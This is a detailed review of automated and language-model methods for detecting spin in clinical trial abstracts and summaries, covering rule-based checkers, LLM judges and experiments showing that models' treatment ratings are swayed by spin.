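An ordinary program can check some criteria without a language model. For example, it can compare the numbers in a summary with those in the paper, and it will give the same answer every time.

Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, apply this idea to papers that a model drafts in stages, from the analysis and figures to the text and the compliance check. Between stages, programs look for particular errors. If they find one, they halt the process and point to the offending line. The toolkit has 21 of these detectors in five families:

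| Family | What the programs compare | What a pass shows | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | References against PubMed and CrossRef, two databases of published papers | The cited paper exists and has those authors | Whether it supports the sentence |
| Numbers | Figures in the text against the source data and the analysis output; exclusions against the final sample | The figures match and add up | Whether they are the right ones to report |
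| Scope | The conclusion's wording against the study design; the adjustments against the likely confounders | The conclusion avoids certain claims that the design can't support | Whether it overreaches in some other way |
| Reporting | The paper against the list of required items, the names of the guidelines and the flow diagram | A checklist covers the items and the counts agree | Whether each item is adequate |
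| Style and code | The text and analysis scripts against fixed conventions | Certain known faults are absent | Whether the analysis is sound |

One demonstration used a survey of 5,010 American adults, in which obesity was associated with diabetes. The survey measured everyone once, so it couldn't show who would develop diabetes later. When the conclusion used language about prognosis, the scope detector flagged the clause and the process stopped. Under human direction, the model reworded the claim as an association, and the new version passed.

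A detector like this looks for particular words in a particular kind of study and can be wrong. The same detector flagged Nam's own paper because the paper repeatedly discusses prognostic claims in such studies. Another raised a false alarm about confounding because it was designed for a different table layout.

To test the detector programs, Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects, one at a time. The programs found all 27 and raised no false alarms on the clean versions, while a model asked once to list every problem found 11. This comparison overstates the programs' advantage because 14 of the defects were in style or code, and many of these were invisible in the text or broke house rules that the model hadn't been given. The model found nine of the other 13.

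The developers also planted the kinds of defects that their detectors were built to find, so the perfect score mainly shows that the programs work as intended. They acknowledge that the score doesn't measure how many natural errors the programs would miss, and they disclose an interest in the toolkit's success.

According to the supplement, all six planted defects in the reporting family concerned the naming of guidelines, such as citing an extension without the main checklist. The test therefore did not measure whether a program can tell that a paper has failed to report harms.

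Numbers are more promising for automatic checking. In three demonstration papers, a script traced 74 of 136 numerical claims (54%) exactly to a table of results. Another 48 were rounded or derived from figures in the tables, and 14 had no match. A checker for summaries would therefore need to do some arithmetic as well as look for identical figures. For the heart-drug trial, it would take 50 of 500 and 60 of 500 from the paper, recalculate the 2-percentage-point difference, the 17% relative reduction and the confidence interval, and compare them with the summary.

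A program could also establish that the interval includes zero. The remaining question is whether the conclusion claims a benefit on the primary outcome, which is narrow enough to give to a model. This is close to Shinohara's procedure for human raters, except that a program classifies the results. But a program can't tell that "a welcome new option for heart patients" claims that benefit, so a misleading summary can pass every numerical check.

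### Penalties that depend on the judge

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) combined both kinds of check. Four models searched the medical literature to answer 65 questions, each based on a Cochrane review from July to October 2026. A fifth model judged each answer one criterion at a time. An answer could earn 10 to 12 points for reporting things like the right direction of effect, the estimate and the harms, and lose points for faults such as overclaiming.

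Before using the criteria, Gumus tested them on empty answers, which should have met none of them. The judge still applied the penalty for refusing to answer on 14 of 30 questions, because it counted an empty answer as a refusal. The problem disappeared when Gumus reworded the penalty to require an explicit refusal. A developer could use the same test to find similar faults in a CONSORT rubric with as little effort.

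Two more models then marked some or all of the same answers. Where the searching models could find the Cochrane review, the second judge agreed with the first on 94% of decisions. The two judges failed similar shares of answers (26% and 28%) for wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence. The rubric prescribes this wording, with "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low, so marking it isn't a matter of taste. Most of the failed answers were worded too strongly. Even among answers from models that had read the review, 18% overstated its certainty.

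The judges disagreed widely about one penalty, which took four points off an answer if it cited an irrelevant source as support. Of the 169 answers that the first and second judges both marked, the first applied the penalty to 1% and the second to 43%. The third judge applied it to 5%. The penalty lowers an otherwise perfect score from 11 points to 7, or from 100% to 64%.

That was enough to change the rankings, even though the judges' overall agreement was 94%. When the review was available, no two searching models differed enough for Gumus to rank them under the first judge, but three pairs did under the second. Without the penalty, no pair did under either judge.

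Part of the trouble was that the rule doesn't say whether an answer may cite a source it openly describes as indirect or as background, and many of the penalised answers had done this. The judges also saw only the answer and a list of the papers the model had retrieved, not the papers' contents, so they had little basis for deciding what was relevant.

Gumus used a program to apply the penalty for invented citations because, in a pilot, the judge had sometimes applied it wrongly and sometimes missed it. The program compares each identifier in the answer with those that the model retrieved. It flagged ten answers, but eight contained a mistyped identifier for a real paper that the model had retrieved. The check showed only that the identifiers didn't match, but the rubric treated this as fabrication and deducted six points.

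No physician has graded the answers yet, so nobody knows which judge is closest to expert opinion. Gumus plans to have physicians mark 52 of them without seeing the judges' decisions. If the physicians also disagree about what counts as irrelevant, the rule will need rewriting, because a better judge won't help.

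## How well automated tools detect spin

Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues (2020) introduced the first program for detecting spin in *DeSpin*. They wrote separate procedures for three types of spin and left the final decision to a person, because they thought the concept too complex for a program to give a yes-or-no answer on whether an abstract contains spin.

The most elaborate procedure looks for outcome switching:

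1. Find the primary outcome in the trial's registry entry and in the article.
2. Find the outcomes whose results the abstract reports.
3. Compare the primary outcome with each reported one. If none of them matches, warn the user that the primary outcome is missing.
4. If one matches, check whether it comes first and whether it sits in a clause that begins with a word like "although".

One of their examples is a cancer trial whose primary outcome was overall survival. The abstract reported a higher rate of complete tumour removal, "although it failed to demonstrate a survival benefit". The program matches "survival" to "overall survival", so it doesn't flag the primary outcome as missing, but it does give a warning because the outcome appears in the "although" clause.

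The second procedure searches for claims that two treatments are similar, and gives a warning if it finds no sign that the trial was designed to show this. The breast cancer abstract's "at least as effective" fits this pattern. The third procedure flags any sentence that reports improvement in one group of patients without comparing it with the other group.

| Step | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
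| Find the primary outcome | 87% | 90% | 0.88 |
| Find the reported outcomes | 81% | 78% | 0.79 |
| Decide whether two outcomes match | 89% | 91% | 0.90 |
| Find claims of similarity | 85% | 88% | 0.86 |
| Find comparisons within one group | 72% | 91% | 0.80 |

These are good scores for 2020, but they are scores for single steps, and Koroleva and colleagues give none for the whole chain. Suppose an abstract does report its primary outcome. To recognise this, the program has to find the outcome in the article, find it again in the abstract and match the two. If the errors are independent, it gets through all three steps $0.90\times0.78\times0.91$, or 64%, of the time. In the other cases it has nothing to compare or wrongly warns that the outcome is missing. (This is a rough figure, because the team scored the first two steps word by word and authors often mention the primary outcome more than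 once.)

Koroleva was also the only person to label the team's own data, with advice from Boutron and other specialists. Two raters often disagreed about spin in the robotics trials, so a program that agrees with one person 90% of the time might agree less often with another.

### Comparing outcomes

It is hard to tell from wording alone whether two outcomes match. In one pair from Koroleva's data, the primary outcome is "log HbA1c" and the reported outcome is "glycaemic control". These count as a match even though they share no words, because HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. In another pair, the primary outcome is "blood pressure" and the reported outcome is "systolic BP". These look more alike but count as different, because systolic pressure is only the upper of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.

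Under this comparison, a reported outcome may be broader than the primary one but not narrower, since a narrower one leaves something out. Accepting broader outcomes is debatable. "Glycaemic control" could equally describe a fasting glucose test, so researchers who had switched tests could hide the switch behind the broader term. CONSORT 2025 defines an outcome by five elements, including the measurement and the time point, and "glycaemic control" doesn't specify either.

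*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, October 2026) tested language models on the same data. The researchers removed duplicate pairs, used 300 of the remaining pairs to develop their method and kept 2,496 for the final test. They asked each model whether the two outcomes in a pair matched and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as a similarity score. They converted this score into a yes-or-no answer using a cut-off chosen on 100 of the development pairs.

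A majority vote of three models performed best, with an F1 of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.90. About 21% of the test pairs matched, so a program that always answered "different" would have an accuracy of 0.79. Comparing word stems alone gave an F1 of 0.65.

The published precision and recall imply that the vote missed about 110 of the 534 matching pairs (21%) and wrongly matched about 135 of the 1,962 different ones (7%). A missed match would make a properly reported primary outcome look as if it were missing. If the vote wrongly matched the primary outcome to a different one, the program would miss a switch, and this risk rises with the number of outcomes in the abstract. For an abstract that leaves out the primary outcome and reports six others, the chance of at least one wrong match is $1-0.93^6$, or about 35%, if the errors are independent.

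Koroleva's team had earlier trained versions of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, on labelled pairs and reported F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.90. The comparison somewhat favours BERT, because Ajdovec and colleagues did no training and because the Koroleva data still contained the duplicates, which can make a test easier if the same pair appears in both training and testing. Still, a developer with a few thousand labelled pairs should probably try training a small model before prompting a general one.

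The models often accepted an outcome that the abstract had only partly reported, so the Ljubljana team also tried instructing them that the reported outcome must include every component of the primary one. This raised one model's F1 from 0.72 to 0.75, but Llama 3 applied the instruction so strictly that its recall fell from 58% to 33%. A rule in a specification could also affect models this differently, so a developer should test its wording on each model that will apply it.

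Unlike BERT, language models can give reasons for their answers. For example, one model explained that the phrase "GDS scores" did report on depression because the GDS is a scale for measuring depression in elderly people. The team found more than half of the explanations useful, but about one in ten contained hallucinations, so a writer would have to check such feedback before acting on it.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters because the team ran them on a single graphics card, and the work dates from the 2024–25 academic year. Larger models have done better on a related task. In *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Ying, Vorland and colleagues used three OpenAI models to compare the outcomes researchers registered before a trial with those they entered in the registry afterwards. They divided the work into 16 small tasks and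 took the answer that at least two of the models gave. On 150 trials, this majority vote was 99.8% accurate at matching outcomes and 87% to 95% accurate at detecting a change in a particular element, such as the time point.

Part of this improvement comes from using a registry, which lists outcomes separately, so the models didn't have to find them in running text, as DeSpin did least well. The human raters also judged answers the models had already given, and Ying and colleagues hadn't yet reconciled the raters' disagreements. They suggest extending the method to published papers.

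In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o alone to look for changes to primary outcomes in registry records. On 100 human-labelled records, its F1 was 0.88 for added outcomes, 0.81 for removed ones and 0.67 for modified ones. They then ran it on 27,227 drug trials and found changes in 41%. Modifications were by far the most common change, found in 33% of trials, so the 41% figure depends mostly on the type of change that GPT-4o detected least accurately. A registry change also isn't necessarily spin, since researchers may have a good reason for it and may disclose it in the paper.

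Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a system that compares trial reports with registrations and protocols, and can reject a paper as evidence if the results don't support its main claim. They tested how well the system extracts information but not whether experts would agree with its rejections. In published trial reports, it extracted 294 of 370 items correctly, but only 19 of 30 confidence intervals. Some of the reference passages contained several numbers, which made the right answer ambiguous, but a system that often picks the wrong interval can't be trusted to decide whether the results support a claim.

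### Asking for an overall verdict

Newer models can do what Koroleva's team thought unworkable. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories, and asked whether each abstract contained any. On 60 reference abstracts, the model had a sensitivity (recall) of 100% and a specificity of 91%, meaning that it correctly classified 91% of the abstracts without spin.

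Perlis then ran the model on 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatry journals. It flagged possible or probable spin in 296 of them (44.6%), including 43.5% of the trials and 49.3% of the meta-analyses.

The first result looks close to perfect, so the origin of the 60 abstracts matters. In a preprint with the same title, Perlis (2024) explains that 30 had spin and the other 30 were versions edited to remove it. All 60 are about cancer, not psychiatry, and come from *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, a 2014 experiment by Boutron's team with 300 clinicians. The breast cancer abstract is one of them.

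GPT-4 Turbo could have seen the abstracts in training, because they are publicly available as a supplement to the 2014 article and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists a knowledge cut-off of December 2023. Nobody has shown that it did, and its ten errors suggest that it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But a test on abstracts published after the cut-off would be much more convincing.

The abstracts may also be unusually easy to tell apart. Every trial had non-significant primary outcomes, and the editors replaced the spin with plain statements that the treatment had failed. Both of the rewritten examples that Yun and colleagues print conclude that the new treatment "was not more effective" than the alternative. Few authors write a sentence like that, so a model could pass most of the test by looking for one. The test can't be trivial, though, because the 22 models that Yun's team tried on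 the same 60 abstracts averaged only 67% accuracy, and 60% on a newer set.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. Perlis had the model score each abstract four times and counted all 240 answers, which gives a confidence interval for sensitivity of 98% to 100%. But the four answers about each abstract aren't independent, especially as Perlis set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. If each of the 30 abstracts with spin were counted once, the interval would start at about 88%.

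The specificity matters more for the psychiatry figure, as Perlis acknowledges. If the model finds every case of spin, the true share of abstracts with spin is

$$p=\frac{q-(1-s)}{s}$$

where $q$ is the share that the model flags and $s$ is its specificity. With $q=0.446$ and $s=0.91$, the true share is 39%. However, many psychiatry abstracts report treatments that worked, and their authors have every right to sound pleased. The reference abstracts contained nothing of this kind, so the model may raise more false alarms on ordinary ones. If its specificity there were only 70%, the true share would be 21%. Having two people rate a random hundred of the 663 abstracts would narrow this down a lot.

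Perlis reports whether abstracts contained spin but not which types. That may be enough to estimate how common spin is, but a writer can't do much with a yes-or-no answer.

### Reading only the conclusion

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, tested for spin without asking a model about it directly. They asked the model whether a trial had met its primary outcome, first showing it only the abstract's conclusion and later the title and full abstract. If the model classifies a failed trial as successful from the conclusion but correctly from the full abstract, the conclusion is probably misleading.

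This replaces a question that people often answer differently with one that has a definite answer. Two of the researchers independently classified 250 cancer trials as positive or negative and agreed on 243 of them (97%). The seven disagreements came from simple mistakes, which they resolved by discussion. The task was easier because they had chosen only trials with two groups and a single primary outcome.

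OpenAI's o1, the best of three models, classified 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusion alone and 97% from the title and full abstract. Of the 104 negative trials, it misread ten only when it had nothing but the conclusion:

| What the conclusion did | Trials |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned the primary outcome | 6 |
| Reported an improvement in the primary outcome for a subgroup | 1 |
| Mixed the primary outcome with better secondary ones, without saying which was which | 1 |
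| Correctly named the better treatment, which was the control | 2 |

The last two are false alarms. One concerned a trial in children with leukaemia, in which total body irradiation led to better survival than the alternative. The model apparently mistook irradiation, the standard treatment, for the new one. A checker could avoid this mistake if someone specified which group was the control.

That leaves eight conclusions with questionable reporting, or about 8% of the negative trials. Human raters usually find spin in a far larger share of trials with non-significant results. They found it in 57% of Khan's cardiology abstracts, and Koroleva and colleagues cite a rate of 47% for cancer trials. These studies used different trials and broader definitions, but the gap is so large that the method must miss most of what people call spin. It finds conclusions that would mislead a reader about the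 trial's main result, but it would usually pass a conclusion that reports the failure and then dwells on a secondary outcome.

Koechli and colleagues also read ten randomly chosen negative trials that o1 had classified correctly. Seven had clear conclusions, and two mentioned secondary outcomes or subgroups alongside the primary outcome. The tenth reported the primary outcome only for a subgroup with a positive result, much like one of the conclusions that had led the model to misclassify a trial. One case in ten gives only a very rough estimate, but if the same rate held for the 90 or so other negative trials, the method would have missed about as many questionable conclusions as it found. The method also can't detect spin in trials that met their primary outcome, as 146 of the 250 did.

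The method detects spin only when a misleading conclusion leads the model to misclassify the trial. Koechli's team notes that o1 may have seen some of the abstracts in training, and argues that this should matter less for mismatches than for overall accuracy. But a model that has memorised a trial's failure will classify the trial correctly however misleading the conclusion is, and the method will miss the spin. A more capable model might also infer that a trial failed because its conclusion never mentions the primary outcome. Better models may therefore flag fewer misleading conclusions, and a developer should check for this before upgrading the model.

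### Types of spin without a tested detector

| Method | What a warning means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes | The text omits the primary outcome or plays it down | A wrong conclusion about an outcome that it does report |
| DeSpin's rule on similarity | The text calls treatments similar, and the trial wasn't designed to show it | Unsupported claims that one treatment is better |
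| Reading only the conclusion | A reader of the conclusion would think that a failed trial succeeded | Spin in successful trials; praise for secondary outcomes after an admission of failure |
| Asking for an overall verdict | The abstract resembles the model's idea of spin | Unknown outside 60 cancer abstracts |

The first three rows omit unsupported recommendations for practice, the type of spin that the Cochrane members ranked as most likely to mislead. They also omit claims that extend a result to other patients, other drugs in the same class or other outcomes. None of the methods checks whether a significant effect is large enough to matter. DeSpin would also miss the albumin review's claim of safety unless the claim was worded as a comparison. Perlis's prompt may detect some of these, since it included a list of categories, but the reference abstracts can't show how often. Leaving out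 harms is simpler to address because a checklist item already covers it.

*Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) describes a classifier that labels sentences from conclusions as causal claims, cautious causal claims, claims of association or none of these, with a macro F1 of 0.89. The paper reports a causal claim in 31% of 81,132 conclusions. To detect spin, a checker would also have to take the study's design into account.

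*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers broader overstatement. It describes a model trained to find the evidence for a claim in the body of a paper and score from 0 to 1 how far the claim goes beyond it. This is close to what a checker of medical summaries would have to do, and in principle it would cover recommendations and extrapolation. However, all the papers were about machine learning, and other language models produced the scores used for training. Two specialists each rated 30 claims to test those scores, with agreement of 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Nobody seems to have tried the system on clinical trials.

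### Checking a model's own summary

Almost all of these tests used text that people had written. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) still resembles a check on an AI assistant's summaries, because it compared press releases, which are a kind of summary, with the abstracts of the papers they described. The models did worst on direct causal claims, which are among the most important to get right. This kind of comparison also treats the abstract as the truth, so it can't detect spin that is already in the abstract and that the summary repeats faithfully.

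Some developers already scan a model's own writing for spin. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system that produces whole systematic reviews and searches its drafts for 12 patterns of overclaiming. The patterns include treatment recommendations that don't mention the quality of the evidence, long-term claims from short follow-up, and definite statements about pooled results when the individual trials disagree widely. The list covers several types of spin that the other detectors leave out, although matching a phrase such as "clinicians should prescribe" can only identify passages to check.

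Comparing outcomes should be easier for a summary than for a published abstract. The developer can take the primary outcome from the paper or registry once, verify it by hand if necessary, and then check whether the summary reports it. The checker does not have to extract outcomes from an article of several thousand words.

Reading only the conclusion should transfer well too. A model would read the summary without the paper and answer whether the trial met its primary outcome. For simple designs, a program could work out the correct answer from the confidence interval. If the summary of the heart-drug trial is "The drug helps heart patients walk further", the model will probably answer that the trial succeeded. But the interval for hospital admissions, the primary outcome, includes zero, so the summary fails. The model should also be able to answer "can't tell", which Koechli and colleagues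 didn't allow, because leaving the reader unsure about the main result is a different kind of failure. Replacing the drug's name with "treatment A" would make it harder for the model to answer from its training data instead of the summary.

An overall verdict is the least suitable of the three if the checker is given only the summary. Perlis's model could compare each abstract's conclusion with its results, but a two-sentence summary may contain no results. The checker would also need the paper, and no study has measured how accurate it would be with both.

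If the paper itself had switched its primary outcome, only a comparison with the registry entry, which was the first step in DeSpin, would reveal the switch. Suppose the heart-drug researchers had registered hospital admissions as the primary outcome but presented walking distance as primary in the paper. The other two checks would miss this, because a summary that began with walking distance would match the paper, and a model reading it would correctly answer that the outcome named there had improved.

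## Do models that can detect spin keep it out of their summaries?

An experiment with 22 models suggests that choosing a model that detects spin well and telling it not to repeat any isn't enough to ensure honest summaries. The models read the 60 cancer abstracts that Boutron's team had prepared for an experiment on clinicians, so we can compare the models' answers with the clinicians'.

### Clinicians and patients

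In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, 300 clinicians each read one abstract without knowing what the experiment was testing. The abstract was either one of the 30 originals with spin or one of the 30 rewritten versions, so each version had about five readers. The clinicians then rated how likely "treatment A" was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

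The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average rating of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without it, a difference of 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest, but the readers knew far more about trials than most doctors do. They were trial investigators, trial report authors and reviewers of French research grants.

The clinicians also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigour when the abstract had spin. So they seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

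In another randomised trial, overstated conclusions had almost no effect on primary care physicians' ratings of benefit (a change of 0.07 points, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.42), although the physicians did consider such conclusions less valid. The abstracts in that trial reported their primary outcomes clearly, which is some reason to make summaries always include the primary result.

Patients are probably easier to mislead. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 members of an online community for patients and carers. Each person read one news story about a drug study, either as published or rewritten without spin, and answered much the same question about the drug's benefit.

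| Readers | Text | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians | Abstracts of cancer trials | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| 300 patients and carers | News of late-stage randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| 300 patients and carers | News of early, non-randomised trials | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| 300 patients and carers | News of laboratory and animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |

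Lack of expertise may not explain the whole gap between patients and clinicians. When several stories covered the same study, the researchers picked the one with the most spin. They also added warnings to the rewritten stories, such as a note that larger studies were needed, so the patients were responding to the warnings as well as to the missing spin.

### Ratings by 22 models

Yun and colleagues first gave each model a definition of spin and asked whether each abstract contained any. The average accuracy was 67% and the best was 97%. Half of the abstracts had spin, so the few models that always gave the same answer scored 50%.

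In a separate request, the models answered the clinicians' question about benefit. On average, they rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin. The difference ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, both small medical models. For every model except BioMedGPT, the difference was above 1.35, the upper end of the clinicians' interval.

Six models detected spin with an accuracy above 80% but were still generally more susceptible to it than the clinicians. Medical models weren't consistently better than general ones.

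One of the trials tested whether adding "intervention A" to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, helped doctors find precancerous changes. Doctors found them in 21.8% of women with the addition and 19.9% without it, which was not a significant difference. The original abstract instead emphasised women whose earlier smear results were only mildly abnormal. In this group the rates were 14.4% with the addition and 11.4% without it, and the abstract called the increase "clinically meaningful". The p-value was 0.035, but it came from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07, which isn't significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading the original abstract and 3 after reading the rewritten one.

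Some of this difference is reasonable. The rewritten abstract states plainly that the addition was not more effective, so the two versions give different information, and even a perfect reader might rate them differently. But the clinicians read the same pairs, so this can't explain why the models reacted so much more strongly than they did.

The instructions may explain part of it. Yun's team told the models to give only a score, so they couldn't work through the results first, whereas the clinicians could think for as long as they liked.

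### From the abstract to the summary

A model that gives biased ratings could still write an unbiased summary by reporting the facts correctly and leaving the judgement to the reader. To test this, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models explain each abstract in language a fifth grader (a child of about ten) could understand. Three models then rated the treatment's benefit from these summaries alone.

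The judges' ratings were between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher, depending on the judge, when the summary came from an abstract with spin. When the same three models read the original abstracts instead, the difference was between 2.50 and 4.40 points. So simplifying the text seems to have removed hardly any of the effect. Yun's team could not tell whether models ever add to the spin in an abstract, but the similar ranges suggest that they didn't add much on average.

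The published examples show how spin can remain in a summary whose facts are mostly right. OpenBioLLM 70B summarised a trial of 359 patients who had one to three brain tumours. Its summary of the original abstract reported that treatment A made no difference to how long patients lived or stayed independent, but ended with the treatment's success in stopping tumours from coming back. Its summary of the rewritten abstract gave similar findings, but also mentioned side effects and ended by concluding that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes.

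Both summaries include the disappointing results, so checking for those would not tell the summaries apart. Checking for a mention of side effects would, and a rule about how a summary should end might too.

Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B made a more obvious mistake when summarising a trial in children with leukaemia. Its summary of the original abstract said that the treatment "didn't really change how long the kids lived", but also that girls did better than boys and that the treatment was "a good thing for survival". The two quoted statements contradict each other, so a consistency criterion should catch the error. The summary of the rewritten abstract said that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine.

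The judges are a weakness of this test because they are models that spin strongly affects. A patient who read the brain tumour summary might give more weight to the sentence about survival than OpenBioLLM did. The experiment shows that something in the summaries still influenced these models, but not how much it would influence a person.

### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues then tried three changes to the request for a rating. They gave the model the correct answer on whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier answer, or asked it, in the same request, to decide whether there was spin and then rate the benefit. All three prompts also told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract with spin.

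The figures below show how much higher each model rated a treatment when the abstract had spin:

| Model | No mention of spin | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.90 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 2.53 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
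| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| **Mean of all 22** | **3.38** | **1.94** | **2.59** | **1.14** |

The model's own label helped less than the correct one, as expected from detectors that are often wrong. An unreliable label helps less than its accuracy suggests, which makes a mediocre detector a poor basis for a remedy. Suppose that the label "contains spin" lowers a rating by $d$ points compared with the label "does not contain spin". Correct labels then reduce the rating difference between the two versions by $d$. If half of the abstracts have spin, labels with accuracy $a$ reduce it by only $(2a-1)d$, because false alarms lower the ratings of honest abstracts too. At 67% accuracy, that is 34% of the full benefit. The observed benefit was 55% (0.79 points out of 1.44), so the formula is only a rough guide.

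More surprisingly, asking the model to detect spin and rate in one request worked better than giving it the right answer. The combined request reduced the difference for all 22 models, including those that were bad at detecting spin. A model may be more likely to give a cautious score after writing "yes, this contains spin" itself than after reading the same label in its instructions. Yun's team designed the prompt this way because models often do better when they write out an intermediate step.

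However, a model that labelled every abstract as spin and lowered all its ratings would also show a smaller difference, without reading the results any better. For the colposcopy trial, the combined prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the original abstract from 7 to 4, but it also lowered the rating of the honest version from 3 to 2. AlpaCare overcorrected so far that it rated treatments lower when the abstract had spin. Every treatment in the experiment had failed on its primary outcome, so scepticism was never a mistake. A developer who wanted to use this prompt would have to check that it doesn't make the model underrate treatments that work.

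The results were weaker on a second set of abstracts. Yun and colleagues collected 150 abstracts that human raters had identified as containing spin, from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write the versions without it. With no mention of spin, the average difference in ratings was 1.99 points. The correct label reduced the difference to 1.05, but the model's own label left it at 2.00. Combining the two questions helped somewhat, but less than the correct label did.

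Average detection accuracy was only 60% on this set, and the formula would give the models' own labels 20% of the full benefit. But the rewritten versions may partly explain these results. If GPT-4o left some spin in them, the two versions of each abstract would be more alike, which would shrink the difference in ratings. A model that correctly detected the remaining spin would also be marked wrong. No clinicians rated these abstracts, so there is no human figure to compare with the 1.99.

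### Giving a rule its own step

Koechli and colleagues asked models directly whether cancer trials had met their primary outcomes. With the title and abstract, GPT-3.5 answered correctly for 90% of trials and GPT-4o for 93%. Yun's team used the same version of GPT-3.5 and a slightly earlier GPT-4o, and in their experiment spin raised both models' ratings by more than three points. Koechli's trials weren't chosen for having spin, so they were probably easier to read correctly. Still, it seems likely that the models in Yun's experiment could often have worked out that a treatment had failed if someone had asked them.

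A developer should therefore not assume that a model will apply a rule just because it can answer questions about it. A line such as "do not repeat spin" somewhere in a long specification is like the request that didn't mention spin, in that nothing makes the model stop and look at the primary result. It may be better to turn the rule into a step of the task. For a summary of a trial, the steps could be:

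1. Name the primary outcome and give its result with the confidence interval.
2. Decide whether that result shows a difference between the treatments.
3. Quote any claim in the authors' conclusion that goes beyond the results.
4. Write the summary from the first two answers, leaving out the quoted claims.

For the heart-drug trial, the model would first have to write down the non-significant result for hospital admissions, which would make it harder to then write a summary about walking distance. If the summary is misleading, an auditor can also use the written steps to tell whether the model misunderstood the result or understood it and then ignored it. These two faults need different fixes.

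However, nobody seems to have tested whether steps like these produce better summaries. Yun's three prompts changed the models' ratings, but the team did not use those prompts to write the plain-language summaries. A model could complete the first three steps correctly and still write an upbeat paragraph at the end.

There is better evidence that itemised instructions make summaries more complete. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts of 651 surgical trials using the full papers and detailed instructions based on CONSORT. The average completeness score rose from 9.1 to 16.5 out of 25, although the new abstracts were 43 words shorter on average. The score for reporting harms rose from 37% to 80% of the maximum.

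GPT-4o also did the scoring, so some of the improvement may reflect lenient marks. The rubric's 14 items don't include the conclusion, so a rewritten abstract could keep the original's spin there word for word without losing a point. We therefore can't tell from this study whether a rule against spin would work as well as a request for the number of patients.

### Tests with lay readers

Yun's summaries were for people without medical training, but no such people read them. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries from a newer model on lay readers. Fifty American adults with no medical background each read three review summaries written by experts from the Cochrane Collaboration. They then asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 questions about three other reviews, and it wrote them a personalised summary of each.

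The readers understood the personalised summaries better than the experts' summaries. But they always read the experts' summaries first and had to ask at least three questions before they received a personalised one, so practice and extra time with the material may explain some of the improvement. In a separate comparison of five models, personalisation could also increase the risk of inventing facts and reinforcing what the reader already believed.

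The comprehension questions covered why each review was done and what it found. They were not designed to detect whether spin had made readers too optimistic about a treatment. Readers' opinions of a summary wouldn't reveal this either. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated summaries by models and by humans about equally but understood the human ones better.

Researchers could test this properly by reusing the design of the news-story trials. They could have a model summarise abstracts with and without spin, show each reader one summary and ask how likely the treatment is to help. Boutron and colleagues had 150 readers for each version, enough to detect a difference of about one point. Their volunteers were unpaid, and all three trials were finished within a month. Adding a group that reads summaries from a model following the four steps would show whether the steps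 make any difference to patients.

### Newer models

The 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so they may check the primary result without a special prompt. That is a good reason to expect better results, but the most similar tests don't measure this.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 trial summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and health insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Connecting the models to a database of medical knowledge raised the automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013. Like the comparison of press releases with abstracts, this kind of score can't detect spin that a summary copies from its source.

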